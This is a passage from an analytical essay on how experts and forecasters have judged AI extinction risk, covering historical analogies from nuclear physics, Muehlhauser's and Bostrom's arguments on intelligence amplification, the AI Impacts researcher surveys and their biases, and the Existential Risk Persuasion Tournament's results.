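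Miller made a similar argument about investors, using a horse race. A $100 bet with a 5% chance of paying out $1,000 is a bad bet, because the average payout is $50. But if the world ends when the horse loses, a gambler who cares only about having money to spend can ignore the 95% chance of losing, because money would be worthless in that case. The bet then looks like a certain gain of $900. The same reasoning could draw investors to an AI company whose product will either make them rich or kill everyone.

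Greater intelligence wouldn't necessarily help the people in Miller's examples, since they may understand their situation perfectly. How they value the outcomes matters more. Anna Salamon, then a researcher at MIRI, pointed out that Germany would have profited from being first to build the atomic bomb, whereas nobody profits from an AI that kills everyone. On her view, rivals who understand the danger have a strong reason to cooperate. Miller's race is most tempting to leaders who think the danger is small, or who think that losing to a rival would be almost as bad as dying. The economist Robin Hanson called Miller's assumptions extreme and unlikely, but he does not explain why in the reply that Muehlhauser quotes.

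### Rutherford, Szilard and the chain reaction

Nuclear physics offers a partial test of these ideas, because experts had to judge an unprecedented danger before anyone could observe it. In 1933 Ernest Rutherford, one of the leading nuclear physicists of his time, told a scientific meeting that talk of using atomic energy was "moonshine". As Badash (1986) quotes him, he limited the claim to what was possible "with the means at present at our disposal and with our present knowledge", although people often cite the remark as a great expert's blunder.

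Rutherford had a good physical reason, which the American Nuclear Society's *Anniversary* describes. Physicists were then splitting nuclei by firing protons at them, and he was right that accelerating all the protons took far more energy than the few successful hits released.

Leo Szilard, a Hungarian physicist living in London, thought about neutrons instead. They have no electric charge, so the nucleus doesn't repel them. In autumn 1933 it occurred to him that an element might release two neutrons whenever it absorbed one. One neutron would lead to two, two to four, and 80 doublings would produce about a million billion billion. In *England 1933*, Szilard recalls that he had been pondering Rutherford's remark, though he remembered it without the qualification. He had also recently read an H. G. Wells novel that predicted atomic bombs. Yudkowsky's chapter warns against taking evidence from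 fiction, so a reader of it could easily have made the mistake of dismissing Szilard because of the novel.

Szilard's own theory was mostly wrong at first. He applied for a patent in 1934 and had the British authorities keep it secret, but he didn't know of any element that would sustain the reaction. One of his proposals alternated between carbon and beryllium and required neutrons that travelled in pairs, which nobody had observed. A physicist who read the application at the time would have had good reason to doubt it. Chemists in Germany supplied what was missing in late 1938, when they split uranium. Szilard saw what this meant sooner than most people because he had spent years thinking about chain reactions.

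Even then, Enrico Fermi, another great physicist, answered the idea of a uranium chain reaction with "Nuts!" According to If Anyone Builds It's *When Leo Szilard Saw the Future*, the physicist Isidor Rabi asked him what he meant. Fermi said there was a remote possibility, perhaps 10%, and Rabi replied that 10% was not remote. They were arguing about how large a chance deserves attention. Fermi later changed his mind, and in 1942 he led the team that built the first working reactor. The reactor's success doesn't by itself prove that 10% was a bad estimate.

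These events show that an outstanding expert can be right about every known method and still give a misleading impression of what will soon be possible. They don't show that outsiders foresee more than experts, because Szilard was a trained physicist too. One case also can't show how often worried experts are right. People retell the story because Szilard was proved right, and they forget the physicists whose alarming ideas came to nothing. To estimate how often such alarms are justified, a historian would have to collect all the warnings and reassurances that physicists gave in those years, including the forgotten ones.

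Szilard's foresight did not stop the technology from being developed, either. In 1939 he helped write the letter in which Albert Einstein told President Roosevelt that atomic bombs might be possible. Szilard feared that Germany would build them first, and the letter helped start the American bomb programme.

### Igniting the atmosphere

One alarming idea in nuclear physics did turn out to be false. During the Manhattan Project, the American programme to build the atomic bomb, the physicist Edward Teller suggested that an explosion might start a nuclear reaction that would spread through the atmosphere. His colleagues calculated that it would not. They tested the first bomb in July 1945, and the atmosphere did not ignite.

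Sinick thought that the physicists had dismissed this danger without much double-checking, and he expected later generations to check such risks more thoroughly. A reader of *Elites and AI* objected, citing a careful report, *Ignition of the Atmosphere with Nuclear Bombs*. Another reader pointed out that it dates from August 1946, a year after the bombing of Hiroshima. The readers could only guess how good the calculations had been before the first test, which is what matters.

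This episode is more encouraging than the Rutherford story. Experts thought of a catastrophe that had never happened, took it seriously and settled the matter by theory, without trial and error. But the good outcome doesn't prove they were careful enough. The atmosphere would have survived even if their calculation had been sloppy, because the reaction was physically impossible.

Another calculation in the same field went badly wrong. Yudkowsky describes the Castle Bravo test of 1954. American weapon designers expected an explosion of four to eight megatons and got fifteen, because their equations left out a reaction in one form of lithium. The fallout spread further than planned and killed at least one person. The designers were experts using much the same physics, so expertise of this kind doesn't guarantee a correct answer. They also had well-tested equations, while no comparable theory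 predicts what a highly capable AI system will do.

Sinick's forecast that checking would improve is open to some doubt. A reader quoted an earlier post that compared the 1946 report with a much later review of whether a new particle accelerator, the Relativistic Heavy Ion Collider, could cause a disaster. The post described the 1946 report as the work of curious investigators and the later review as public relations. This is only an opinion about two documents, but it suggests that institutions can become more defensive as they come to depend on public approval and funding.

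### Muehlhauser on making people smarter

More intelligent leaders and researchers might handle AI safely even if today's fail to. Later in 2013, Muehlhauser published quick notes on intelligence amplification, the raising of human cognitive ability by biological or technical means. He considered five ways it might affect the chances of "friendly" AI, meaning powerful AI whose goals remain good for humanity, compared with those of unfriendly AI.

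The most dramatic possibility was that only a large team of people with IQs above 200 could build friendly AI, while people with IQs of 130 to 170 could build unfriendly AI through trial and error. On the usual scale, with an average of 100 and a standard deviation of 15, an IQ of 200 is so rare that probably nobody alive would have one. If friendly AI did require such a team, humanity would need intelligence amplification before it could build AI safely. Muehlhauser doubted that the requirement was so high. He thought that people with IQs of 130 to 170 could solve the problem in 50 to 150 years if they worked on the right questions and weren't racing against people doing the easier task of building unfriendly AI.

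One reader objected to this test because both teams might eventually announce that they had built a friendly AI, and thought the test should be how likely each team was to be right. A more intelligent team might notice a fatal mistake that the other missed, which would matter a great deal if there were only one chance.

Muehlhauser also considered keeping the technology secret so that only safety researchers could use it. He thought this would be extremely hard, but that it might work if the treatment carried, say, a 10% chance of cancer, since dedicated safety researchers might accept that risk while most AI researchers refused it. He credited Shulman with the idea that cleverer researchers would rely more on understanding their designs and less on computing power and accumulated knowledge. He agreed, but thought the effect would be too small to change the outcome.

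Fourth, amplification might make people more rational and better at philosophy, so that more of them would recognise the danger and act sensibly. Muehlhauser wasn't convinced that these qualities keep rising with IQ above about 140, which roughly one person in 260 reaches. He mentioned Stanovich's research on how people can be intelligent without being rational, and very intelligent people he knew who would welcome an AI that simply maximised a mathematical measure of complexity. He saw one hopeful sign in evidence that atheism becomes more common above an IQ of 140, but a reader couldn't find this in the article he had linked to. Muehlhauser replied that the article showed only that the most prestigious scientists were more atheistic than other scientists, and that he had other reasons for thinking the most prestigious ones had higher IQs.

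His doubt is reasonable, but nobody has tested it directly. Stanovich's experiments mostly used ordinary university students, few of whom would have had IQs above 140. Muehlhauser's acquaintances are a small and unusual sample.

Muehlhauser thought the most important effect would be general acceleration. If amplification worked, people would adopt it widely, and economic growth and science, including AI research, would speed up. He expected this to be harmful because he leaned towards the view that a world with slower growth had a better chance of getting AI right. The conclusion saddened him, and he recalled feeling glee at some economic news before remembering that, on his own theory, it was bad for humanity's prospects. He presented all this as a rough sketch that he might revise, and said that some of his colleagues at MIRI disagreed with parts of it.

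Faster growth is harmful only if it helps capability work more than safety work. This could happen if money buys computers and engineers for capability work, while safety work depends on a few people who need years to think. Muehlhauser did not work out how large that difference was.

### Bostrom on foresight and time

The philosopher Nick Bostrom examined this more thoroughly in *Superintelligence* (2014) and reached a more favourable conclusion about amplification. He begins by imagining a device that speeds up everything. It would make no difference, because every event would still happen in the same order, like a film played at double speed. So all that matters is which processes speed up relative to others.

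He then imagines a lever that speeds up large changes in technology, politics and culture but leaves daily life at its usual pace. Whether to pull it depends on two kinds of risk. A state risk, such as an asteroid strike, lasts as long as the world remains in a certain condition, so the total danger grows with time. A step risk comes from a transition, such as crossing a minefield, where running twice as fast doesn't halve the danger. Bostrom thinks creating superintelligence, meaning AI far more capable than people, could be a step risk.

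State risks are a reason to move quickly, because humanity would be able to protect itself sooner. But Bostrom judged them to be low at present, so a ten-year delay would add little risk and could allow better preparation for the step. If state risks were 0.01% a year, waiting ten years would add about 0.1 percentage points of risk. If the extra preparation cut the risk of the step from 10% to 9%, the delay would remove ten times as much risk as it added.

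Amplifying human intelligence would shorten the time for preparation, but people would also use that time better. Bostrom argues that whether this helps overall depends on the problem. He imagines a future weapon that gives every later war a one-in-ten chance of destroying humanity. To survive, nations would have to learn to live in peace, as the countries of the European Union did after centuries of fighting. If this learning takes generations no matter how clever people are, greater intelligence would only bring the weapon sooner.

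He thought keeping a superintelligence under control was different because nobody could practise on one beforehand and history offered no close precedent, so success would depend on foresight and theoretical insight. He expected AI development itself to rely heavily on experiments. People can make up for a lack of brilliance by running more experiments over more years, but this helps less with a problem they have to solve in advance. Greater intelligence should therefore speed up safety work more than capability work.

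Suppose, for example, that capability researchers need 20 years of thinking and 20 years of experiments to build superintelligence, and that safety researchers need 50 years of thinking to learn how to control it. Without amplification, superintelligence arrives ten years before researchers can control it. If amplification doubles the speed of thought but not of experiments, capability work takes 30 years and safety work takes 25, so researchers learn how to control superintelligence five years before it is built.

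But the result reverses if safety work also consists mainly of experiments. Suppose it needs 10 years of thinking and 40 of experiments. Amplification then shortens it only from 50 years to 45, while capability work still falls from 40 to 30, so the gap grows from 10 years to 15.

Much of today's safety research consists of experiments on working models, which weakens this part of Bostrom's case. Some philosophers also expect the solution to come from progress in AI. If they are right, safety research can't get far ahead of AI capabilities. Bostrom could reply that experiments on weaker systems may not show how to control a much stronger one, which was also Wei Dai's worry.

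Bostrom's second reason for favouring amplification was that more capable people and societies are more likely to see why the control problem matters. This resembles Sinick's claim about rational people, although Bostrom did not assume that such people are in power. It is less secure than his first reason, because although foresight and careful reasoning help someone follow an argument about superintelligence, intelligent people are also good at finding reasons to reject a conclusion that threatens their work. Bostrom suspected that scientists have a self-serving bias towards thinking that research is always good, and he called his overall conclusion tentative.

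He also proposed, as a general principle, slowing down dangerous technologies and speeding up those that protect against them. Brundage (2015), in *Taking superintelligence seriously*, found this hard to disagree with but complained that the book offers little guidance on which technologies to speed up or slow down, or how. The same difficulty applies to amplification. A treatment that makes people cleverer would be just as useful to the engineers who build stronger AI systems, and they could probably pay more for it.

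## 2012 to 2024: collecting the predictions of AI experts

Bostrom and Muehlhauser argued mainly from theory. In the same years, other researchers began to collect AI experts' predictions, at first only about when machines would match human abilities. Later surveys also covered how likely AI was to cause a catastrophe.

### Ninety-five predictions and a spreadsheet error

*How We're Predicting AI* (Armstrong and Sotala, 2012) uses a list of 257 statements about the future of AI, which two MIRI researchers had gathered from literature published since 1950. Ninety-five of the statements gave a date for AI with roughly human abilities. Armstrong reduced each prediction to a single year, such as the middle of a range or the year to which the writer gave a 50% chance.

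The paper counted 62 of the predictions as expert and 33 as non-expert, and the two sets looked almost the same. In both, more than a third of the predictions put human-level AI between 16 and 25 years ahead. A date like that is convenient for the predictor, because it makes their work sound important but they can't be embarrassed by it for most of their career. Armstrong and Sotala also found little truth in the joke that people expect AI to arrive just in time to save them from death. Only 12 of 55 predictions fell within five years of the predictor's expected death.

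Other writers often repeated the finding that the predictions of experts and non-experts could not be told apart, which fitted well with Tetlock's results, but the finding came from a mistake. In 2016 AI Impacts, a research project on the future of AI, pointed out that the published spreadsheet had no column for who was an expert. One column recorded how the person had arrived at the prediction, and exactly 62 predictions were labelled "expert authority", one of eight possible entries. This label seems to have meant either that an expert had relied on intuition without giving reasons or that a non-expert had relied on what experts thought.

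The comparison had therefore counted the AI researcher Marcus Hutter as a non-expert and the journalist Brad Darrach as an expert. Five people, including the inventor Ray Kurzweil, were in both groups. Armstrong and Sotala agreed they had made the error, and Armstrong re-sorted the predictions by the kind of person who made them. AGI, or artificial general intelligence, means AI that can do most of the intellectual work people can do.

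| Who made the prediction | 10 to 25 years ahead | More than 75 years ahead |
|---|---|---|
| AGI researchers | 54% | 8% |
| Other AI researchers | 27% | 23% |
| Futurists | 47% | 20% |
| Everyone else | 13% | 50% |
| All | 36% | 22% |

These groups look quite different, although Armstrong warned that the data were extremely sparse. The correction doesn't show that experts predict better, because most of the predicted dates were still in the future and nobody could score them. The error also doesn't affect the original paper's separate reason for doubting the experts, which is that people who predict human-level AI get almost no feedback and many of those in the list gave no model or argument. Others assumed that AI would arrive once computers matched the brain's processing power. Armstrong and Sotala objected that this works only if AI needs nothing but steady effort. If it also needs new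 ideas, nobody can predict when they will come.

Only predictions of a fairly short wait for AI could have failed by 2012, which weakens another of Armstrong and Sotala's arguments. A prediction made in 1960 that AI would take 100 years, for example, could not have failed yet. Fifteen of the predictions had failed, and these had put AI about as far ahead as the rest did. Armstrong and Sotala took this as a hint that the newer predictions shared the old errors.

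### Who goes into the field

AGI researchers may expect AGI to arrive early because of what they know. They may also have entered the field because they already expected this, since someone who thinks AGI is 150 years away has little reason to spend a career on it.

In a class of 200 equally well-informed computing students, half might expect AGI within 25 years. If 20% of these optimists and 5% of the other students went into AGI research, the field would gain 20 optimists and five others. A survey would find that 80% of these researchers expect AGI within 25 years, compared with 50% of the class, although none of them had learned anything new. The figure would rise further if researchers who lost hope moved to other work.

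*Shrinking AGI timelines*, a review by the careers advice organisation 80,000 Hours, makes a similar point about the heads of AI companies, who also have a reason to talk up their products when they need money. But it adds that they can see systems the public can't and have been among the most accurate about recent progress, even if they were too optimistic. Self-selection is a reason to trust a group's average opinion less, but the group may still be right.

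How worried people are can also affect whether they take part. *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (2026) describes an audience at Harvard that answered almost the same question about extinction as a large sample of AI researchers. Before the event began, the audience's median answer was between 40% and 60%, compared with 5% for the researchers. The audience answered more than two years after the researchers and the wording differed slightly, so self-selection probably explains only part of the gap.

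A list of published predictions has this problem too, because people who expect nothing dramatic seldom publish a forecast. One remedy is to ask everyone in a defined group the same questions and hope that most reply. For a survey in 2012 and 2013, described in *Future progress in artificial intelligence* (2025), Bostrom and Müller wrote to the 100 most cited people in AI. They asked them to reply even if they thought the exercise "futile or misguided", and explained that the results would reflect the field only if nearly everybody answered.

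### The surveys of AI researchers

The best-known surveys are a series led by Katja Grace of AI Impacts. In 2016 and 2022, her team invited people who had recently published at either of two leading AI conferences. From 2023, it invited those who had recently published at any of five leading conferences or in a journal. *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (Grace, Stewart and colleagues, 2024) first reported the 2023 results, and a fuller account of the 2022 and 2023 surveys appeared in a journal under the same title (Grace, Sandkühler and colleagues, 2025). *Forecasting AI Progress* (Zhang, Dreksler and colleagues, 2022) describes a similar survey that a separate team ran in 2019.

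A fourth survey in Grace's series took place in December 2024, but the results came out only in September 2026. *Nem csak a techcégek lázadói félnek* (2026), an article on the Hungarian business news site Portfolio, gives the main figures. The table shows when, according to each group's combined forecast, there would be a 50% chance that machines could do every task, or every job, better and more cheaply than people.

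| Survey | Researchers counted | Response rate | Every task | Every job | Median chance of extinction or something as bad |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2016 | 352 | 21% | 2061 | 2136 | 5% |
| 2019 | 296 | 20% | 2060 | – | 2% |
| 2022 | 738 | 17% | 2060 | 2164 | 5% |
| 2023 | 2,778 | 15% | 2047 | 2116 | 5% |
| 2024 | 1,580 | 10% | 2042 | 2098 | 10% |

The last column combines answers to two questions. The 2016 and 2019 figures are for "extremely bad" long-run effects of human-level AI, with extinction as the example. The later figures are for AI causing human extinction "or similarly permanent and severe disempowerment". In 2022 and 2023, the median answer to both questions was 5%.

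The data in even the newest of these surveys were more than 18 months old when they were published. According to Portfolio, the survey's organisers also think researchers at the leading AI companies are under-represented, because those companies publish less than they used to. A much smaller poll from October 2026 suggests how far opinion may have moved since. Playtech's *Cercetătorii avertizează asupra celui mai mare risc al AI* reports that 22% of the 103 AI researchers polled said AGI already existed and 4% said it was impossible, though all of them had been given the same definition.

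### Every task, or every job

In 2023, the predicted date for machines being able to do every job was 69 years later than the date for every task. The gap was at least 56 years in all four of Grace's surveys. This is strange because jobs consist of tasks, so machines that can do every task better and more cheaply than people should be able to do every job. Both questions included an instruction to consider only what machines could do, not whether employers would use them.

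The two questions went to different people, so no researcher had to contradict themselves to produce this result. But Grace's team chose at random who got each question, 1,714 people for one and 774 for the other, and random groups of that size should give similar answers if the questions mean the same thing.

Grace and colleagues say they don't know the cause. One difference is that only the question about tasks included the assumption that science would continue without major disruption. Another is that before answering the question about jobs, people had to estimate dates for four particular jobs, including surgeon and truck driver, and then name a job that would be among the last to be automated. They most often named jobs in computing and mathematics, the category that includes their own. Thinking about hard cases may have led them to give later dates, just as detailed scenarios led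 people to give higher probabilities in Tetlock's experiment on Canada.

### The effect of wording

A second experiment within the surveys is harder to explain away. Half of the respondents estimated how likely a milestone was within 10, 20 and 40 or 50 years. The other half estimated how many years it would take to reach a 10%, 50% and 90% chance. Both questions were about the same beliefs, but in 2023 the first group gave an even chance of machines doing every task within 34 years, and the second group gave 17 years. The published date of 2047 combines the two groups' answers. The first group's answers alone would have given 2057, and the second group's 2040.

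The earlier surveys had the same problem. Zhang and colleagues tested whether respondents' backgrounds or the wording of the questions predicted the dates respondents gave. When they considered both together, only the wording had a significant effect.

The dates also depend on how analysts fit a smooth curve to each person's three answers and then combine the curves. Adamczewski (2024) points out in *How should we analyse survey forecasts of AI timelines?* that both steps require judgement. The usual curve assumes that the milestone will happen eventually, so it can't properly represent someone who thinks it never will. But these choices may affect the dates less than the wording of the questions does. When Zhang and colleagues combined the 2016 answers in another way, the date moved only from 2061 to 2058.

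Wording can affect estimates of danger much more. Grace and colleagues cite a study in which college graduates, who were not AI experts, estimated the risk of an AI catastrophe. When the researchers first gave examples of unlikely events, such as a 1-in-300,000 chance of dying from lightning, and asked for an answer in the form "1 in X", the estimates fell by a factor of almost a million. In AI Impacts' *FAQ* (2025), Grace replies that a person who means 0.0001% but prefers whole numbers would write 0% or 1%, so a median of 5% is unlikely to come from rounding. This is a fair point about rounding, but the graduates may have had no settled estimate until someone asked them, and the same could be true of some AI researchers.

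### The shift after ChatGPT

The predicted date for every task moved only one year between 2016 and 2022. Between the summer of 2022 and October 2023, it moved 13 years, and the date for every job moved 48 years. The expansion of the sample from two conferences to six venues doesn't explain the change, because researchers from the two original conferences gave answers very similar to those of the other researchers.

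OpenAI had released ChatGPT and GPT-4 in the meantime. The timing is some evidence against the view that AI researchers can see further ahead than other people, because they had years to notice how quickly language models were improving but changed their forecasts sharply only after those releases. 80,000 Hours concludes that they were as surprised as everyone else. It notes that in 2022 they did not expect AI to write simple Python programs until about 2027, though AI could do so by 2024 at the latest. A large change of mind after a surprise is not a fault in itself, and Mellers and colleagues found that the best forecasters updated often.

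Their forecasts for narrower abilities changed much less. For the 32 tasks in both surveys, such as folding laundry, the expected dates moved one year earlier on average, and for 11 of the tasks they moved later. A one-year change on individual tasks seems too small to explain a 13-year change for all tasks together. The long-range forecast may reflect a general impression of AI progress more than a calculation from individual tasks.

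The review *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026) leaves open whether the earlier dates reflect real learning or the old habit of placing AGI 15 to 25 years ahead. Survey forecasts did move into that range. Researchers expected to wait 45 years in 2016, 24 years in 2023 and 18 years in 2024. If habit alone explained the recent forecasts, the predicted date should now move about a year later every year. Between the 2023 and 2024 surveys it moved five years earlier, which is evidence against that explanation, though two surveys are too few to settle the matter.

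Between 2022 and 2023, researchers moved their forecasts for human-level AI 13 years earlier, but they did not rate the danger higher. Their median estimate of the chance of extinction or something as bad stayed at 5%, and their average estimate of the chance of "extremely bad" effects fell from 14% to 9%.

The median then doubled to 10% in 2024, although the answers changed only slightly. In 2023, about 47% of the answers to the three versions of the extinction question were 10% or higher, compared with 51% in 2024. Because people tend to answer in round numbers, this small shift was enough to move the median from 5% to 10%.

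### The researchers who answered twice

Most of these surveys compare different people at different times. In 2019 Zhang and colleagues also went back to all 352 people from the 2016 survey and could match 49 of them to their earlier answers. This group gave an even chance of machines doing every task by 2062 when asked in 2016, and by 2076 when asked in 2019.

The sample was small and the change was not statistically significant, so it could be chance. Still, the same researchers put AI 46 years away when asked in 2016 and 57 years away when asked the same question in 2019. The new sample in 2019 predicted earlier dates for several narrower milestones than researchers had in 2016. For example, the predicted date for an AI writing a bestselling novel moved from 2059 to 2034.

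The new sample's overall date was 2060, almost the same as in 2016, even though the milestone was easier. The new question asked when machines would do more than 90% of economically relevant tasks better than the typical paid worker, whereas the 2016 question covered every task. An easier milestone should come sooner, so either researchers had become more pessimistic about the pace of progress, as the 49 seemed to have done, or they paid little attention to the definition.

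To measure such changes properly, researchers have to question the same people repeatedly. The Forecasting Research Institute now does this with a panel of experts and superforecasters. The panel had reached its eighth round by the time *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* was published.

### Seniority, citations and thought

In the 2023 survey, seniority had little effect on researchers' estimates of how likely extremely bad outcomes are. If expertise improved judgement about AI, we might expect the most experienced researchers to answer differently from beginners. Experience may teach researchers nothing about this question, or beginners may already know all there is to know about it. The surveys can't show which is true, because nobody knows the correct estimate.

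Citation counts matter mainly because they differ between researchers who reply to surveys and those who don't. In 2019, respondents had lower h-indexes than non-respondents (the h-index measures how much a researcher has published and how often others cite it). The survey may therefore have under-represented the most prominent researchers, though Zhang and colleagues saw no worrying bias overall.

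Experts who had thought "a lot" or "a great deal" about the social effects of smarter-than-human machines gave similar or somewhat higher chances of catastrophe than those who had thought less. This could mean that thinking about the problem reveals the danger, or that worried people think about it more. *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?* (2025) used a different measure, familiarity with safety research, and found that the AI experts who knew least about it were the least concerned.

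Forecasts differed more by where people had studied. In 2023, those with a first degree from Asia expected machines to do every task 11 years earlier than the others did, and the earlier surveys found a similar gap. Since all of these people publish at the same conferences and can read the same papers, local opinion or different attitudes to technology may be shaping their forecasts, although the surveys didn't test this.

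Researchers also seem to underestimate how much they disagree. Their predicted dates ranged from a few years to centuries ahead, but 44% thought their own view differed "not much" from a typical AI researcher's. In the same 2023 survey, 55% said that concerns about future AI risks were largely or almost entirely due to misunderstandings of AI research, while more than half themselves put at least a 5% chance on an extremely bad outcome.

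### The people who did not reply

Critics have focused on the low response rates. When Grace (2024) summarised the results in an online forum post, *Survey of 2,778 AI authors*, one reader objected that unconcerned researchers might not have opened the survey and would have answered differently.

If 40% of respondents put the chance of catastrophe at 10% or more, and people with this view were three times as likely to respond as everyone else, the true share among all the researchers invited would be about 18%. If they were only twice as likely, it would be 25%. Another reader, in the discussion of *Survey of 2,778 AI authors*, thought that even a twofold difference in response rates would be surprising, because the invitation presented the survey as being about progress in AI.

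Grace also replies in the *FAQ* that the invitation didn't mention risk, that the team paid respondents $50, and that 95% of those who began the 2023 survey finished it. Some groups were less likely to respond, but this didn't always exaggerate the danger. People with a first degree from Asia replied less often than average and gave higher estimates of the chance of catastrophe, so including them in proportion might have raised the overall estimate slightly.

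Her best evidence comes from people who had thought only "a little" or "very little" about the social effects of such machines. Their median estimate of the chance of extinction or something as bad was also 5%. Campaigners eager to spread their fears can't have produced that number. Milder forms of bias remain possible, since someone who has never thought about extinction may still answer because they find AI exciting.

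However, this defence relies on answers from people who had thought "very little" about the subject, which the survey illustrated with "I can't remember thinking about this." If their median matches everyone else's, enthusiasts have not distorted the result, but much of it consists of first impressions. These researchers have technical expertise, but the question also calls for safety expertise.

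Scientific American's *AI Survey Exaggerates Apocalyptic Risks* reports another complaint, about the survey's links with effective altruism. This movement tries to do as much good as possible and has increasingly focused on existential threats from AI. Critics say this focus draws attention away from present harms such as discrimination and loss of privacy. Grace replies that money for such surveys has been easy to find, so her team had little reason to please its funders. The concern about attention does not bear on whether the survey's numbers are accurate.

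The choice of question affects how worried researchers appear. Portfolio mentions another survey, of more than 4,000 AI researchers, in which only 3% named existential risk as their main concern in answer to an open-ended question. A person can put the chance of extinction at 5% and still worry more about disinformation. Grace also concedes that it isn't clear what respondents were imagining. Some may have meant a permanent loss of human control and thought literal extinction had almost no chance of happening.

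### What a survey of experts can be evidence for

Grace and colleagues accept that AI researchers have no special training in forecasting, but point out that the average of many poor guesses can be quite accurate. Averaging works when people's errors are independent, because some guess too high and others too low, but not when the wording of a question pushes everyone in the same direction. Surveying ten times as many people would make the 17-year and 34-year estimates more precise without showing which is closer to the truth.

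The surveys are much better evidence about what researchers believe. Before them, people could say that nobody who works in AI takes the extinction risk seriously, and Grace considers refuting this claim one of the main uses of the results. The refutation holds even under the worst possible nonresponse bias. In 2023 about 1,200 respondents put the chance of extinction or something as bad at 10% or more. If every researcher who didn't reply considered the danger negligible, those 1,200 would still be about 7% of everyone invited.

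The surveys can also show how opinion changes, because Grace's team has kept the questions almost the same, so the wording effect should distort each survey in roughly the same way. The shift in 2023 was large enough to appear despite that effect, since even the longer of that year's two answers, 34 years, was shorter than the combined answer of 37 years in 2022.

The surveys are weak evidence about the danger itself. 80,000 Hours compares the situation to an aeroplane that 30% of experts expect to explode, which no sensible passenger would board just because the other 70% disagreed. But disagreement among aircraft engineers would itself be alarming, because they have studied many crashes and safe flights. AI researchers have no such record to learn from, and some of those who gave a number had barely considered the question before. Grace recommends treating the numbers as rough estimates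 and as a reason to study the risks urgently and more thoroughly.

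## 2022 to 2024: specialists and skilled forecasters argue over extinction risk

People who answer a survey can give a number for human extinction after a few moments' thought, and nobody asks them to defend it. In 2022 the Forecasting Research Institute tried something more demanding, the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament. From June to October, 169 people forecast threats to humanity and argued with one another about them. The group consisted of 89 superforecasters and 80 experts, whose fields included AI, nuclear war, climate change and dangerous pathogens. (A summary by Rose Hadshar and the institute gives the two numbers the other way round, but 88 superforecasters answered its questions about AI, so there must have been more than 80 of them.)

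### How the tournament worked

Ezra Karger, one of the organisers, describes four stages in *Ezra Karger on what superforecasters and experts think about existential risks* (Rodriguez and Harris, 2024). Participants first made forecasts alone. They then joined teams made up only of superforecasters or only of experts, and revised their forecasts. In the third stage the organisers merged these into mixed teams, and in the fourth each team read the other teams' forecasts. Participants explained their reasons at every stage and wrote more than five million words in total.

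Everyone had to answer the questions about extinction and other great catastrophes occurring by 2030, 2050 and 2100. Each person also received a random selection of 45 shorter-run questions, such as how much a company would spend on the largest AI training run by 2024.

Since nobody can score a forecast of extinction, the institute gave cash prizes to the people whose comments and explanations their teammates voted most useful. It also rewarded accuracy on near-term questions and, on questions about dates after 2030, correct guesses of what other participants would forecast.

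Scott Alexander, on his blog Astral Codex Ten, considered whether being unable to win money by predicting extinction had lowered the superforecasters' estimates of its likelihood. He thought it had not, because most of the money was for other things and honest people with good records will mostly say what they think.

### Extinction and catastrophe by 2100

The tournament counted an event as a catastrophe if it killed more than 10% of humanity within five years, and as extinction if it left fewer than 5,000 people alive. The table gives the median forecasts for events caused by AI. About 30 AI specialists answered these questions.

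| AI-caused event | Superforecasters | AI specialists |
|---|---|---|
| Catastrophe by 2030 | 0.01% | 0.35% |
| Catastrophe by 2050 | 0.73% | 5% |
| Catastrophe by 2100 | 2.13% | 12% |
| Extinction by 2030 | 0.0001% | 0.02% |
| Extinction by 2050 | 0.03% | 1.1% |
| Extinction by 2100 | 0.38% | 3% |

The experts from all fields together put the chance of extinction from any cause by 2100 at 6%, and the superforecasters put it at 1%. They put the chance of a catastrophe from any cause at 20% and 9%, respectively.

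The AI specialists' estimate of the probability of extinction by AI was about eight times the superforecasters'. The ratio was almost as high for extinction by nuclear war, which nuclear specialists put at 0.5% and superforecasters at 0.07%. So the gap over AI can't be entirely due to something specific to AI, such as the difficulty of understanding language models. Specialists in several fields may see dangers that outsiders miss, or people who already fear a danger may be more likely to specialise in it.

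Both groups put the risk of extinction from natural causes such as asteroids at about 0.004%, so the experts did not exaggerate every small risk. Karger takes this as evidence against the idea that experts are just bad with low probabilities. But astronomers can estimate how often large asteroids hit the Earth, so both groups could start from the same figure. Alexander noticed that the groups also agreed about global warming and about how often the World Health Organization would declare an emergency, where past data were good, but disagreed about events that had never happened.

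The two groups also expected fairly similar AI systems. The organisers defined an advanced AI system by a long list of abilities, and the median forecast for its arrival was 2046 among the specialists and 2060 among the superforecasters. Their forecasts for three tests of AI performance in 2030 hardly differed. They disagreed much more about AI's effects on the world. The specialists gave a 25% chance that the world economy would grow by more than 15% in some year before 2100, and the superforecasters gave 2% to 3%.

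A survey after the tournament asked participants to suppose that artificial general intelligence, meaning AI that could cheaply replace human labour or change the world as profoundly, had arrived by 2070. Under that assumption, the median estimate of the chance of human extinction by 2100 rose from 0.225% to 1% among the superforecasters who replied, and from 2% to 6% among the AI specialists. The specialists' median was still six times the superforecasters', down from about nine times. The medians for extinction by 2200 were much closer, at 3% for superforecasters and 7% for specialists.

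### Why four months of argument changed so little

The organisers had hoped that specialists would contribute knowledge, superforecasters would contribute good judgement, and the two groups would agree on better forecasts. Karger, Rosenberg and colleagues (2025) report in *Subjective-probability forecasts of existential risk* that neither group materially changed the other's views.

According to Hadshar's summary, participants who thought extinction unlikely pointed out that millions of people live in remote places, that an AI would have little reason to go to the trouble of hunting them down, and that people would fight back. Those who were more worried listed engineered diseases, nuclear weapons and attacks on supply chains, and noted that an AI might need to succeed only once. The two sides also disagreed about whether governments would keep AI away from critical systems because of the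 danger, or companies would hand those systems over because AI would run them much more efficiently.

Peter McCluskey, a superforecaster who was more worried than most, thought the tournament spread people's attention too thinly. It had 59 questions, and the organisers asked each participant to concentrate on at least 15 and look at more if possible. McCluskey would have preferred to spend the time on a few central disputes, such as how suddenly AI might go from human to superhuman ability. He made progress with one person who doubted that an AI could ever understand cause and effect, by pointing them to the computer scientist Judea Pearl's work on causality. He suspected that this person had other doubts that the two of them never discussed.

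McCluskey also found that many superforecasters in the tournament, which closed a month before ChatGPT came out, regarded recent AI progress as another round of hype. This was reasonable, because people had been overestimating AI for decades. He believed that by 2022 most people were underestimating it instead, but he couldn't find a way to get them to look closely enough to see why.

On Metaculus, a public forecasting site, the estimated chance of an AI catastrophe rose from 6% in summer 2022 to 15% a year later. But when the institute went back to a few tournament participants in May 2023, after the release of GPT-4, most of them kept their old forecasts. Lack of evidence about AI's abilities may therefore not have been the main obstacle to agreement.

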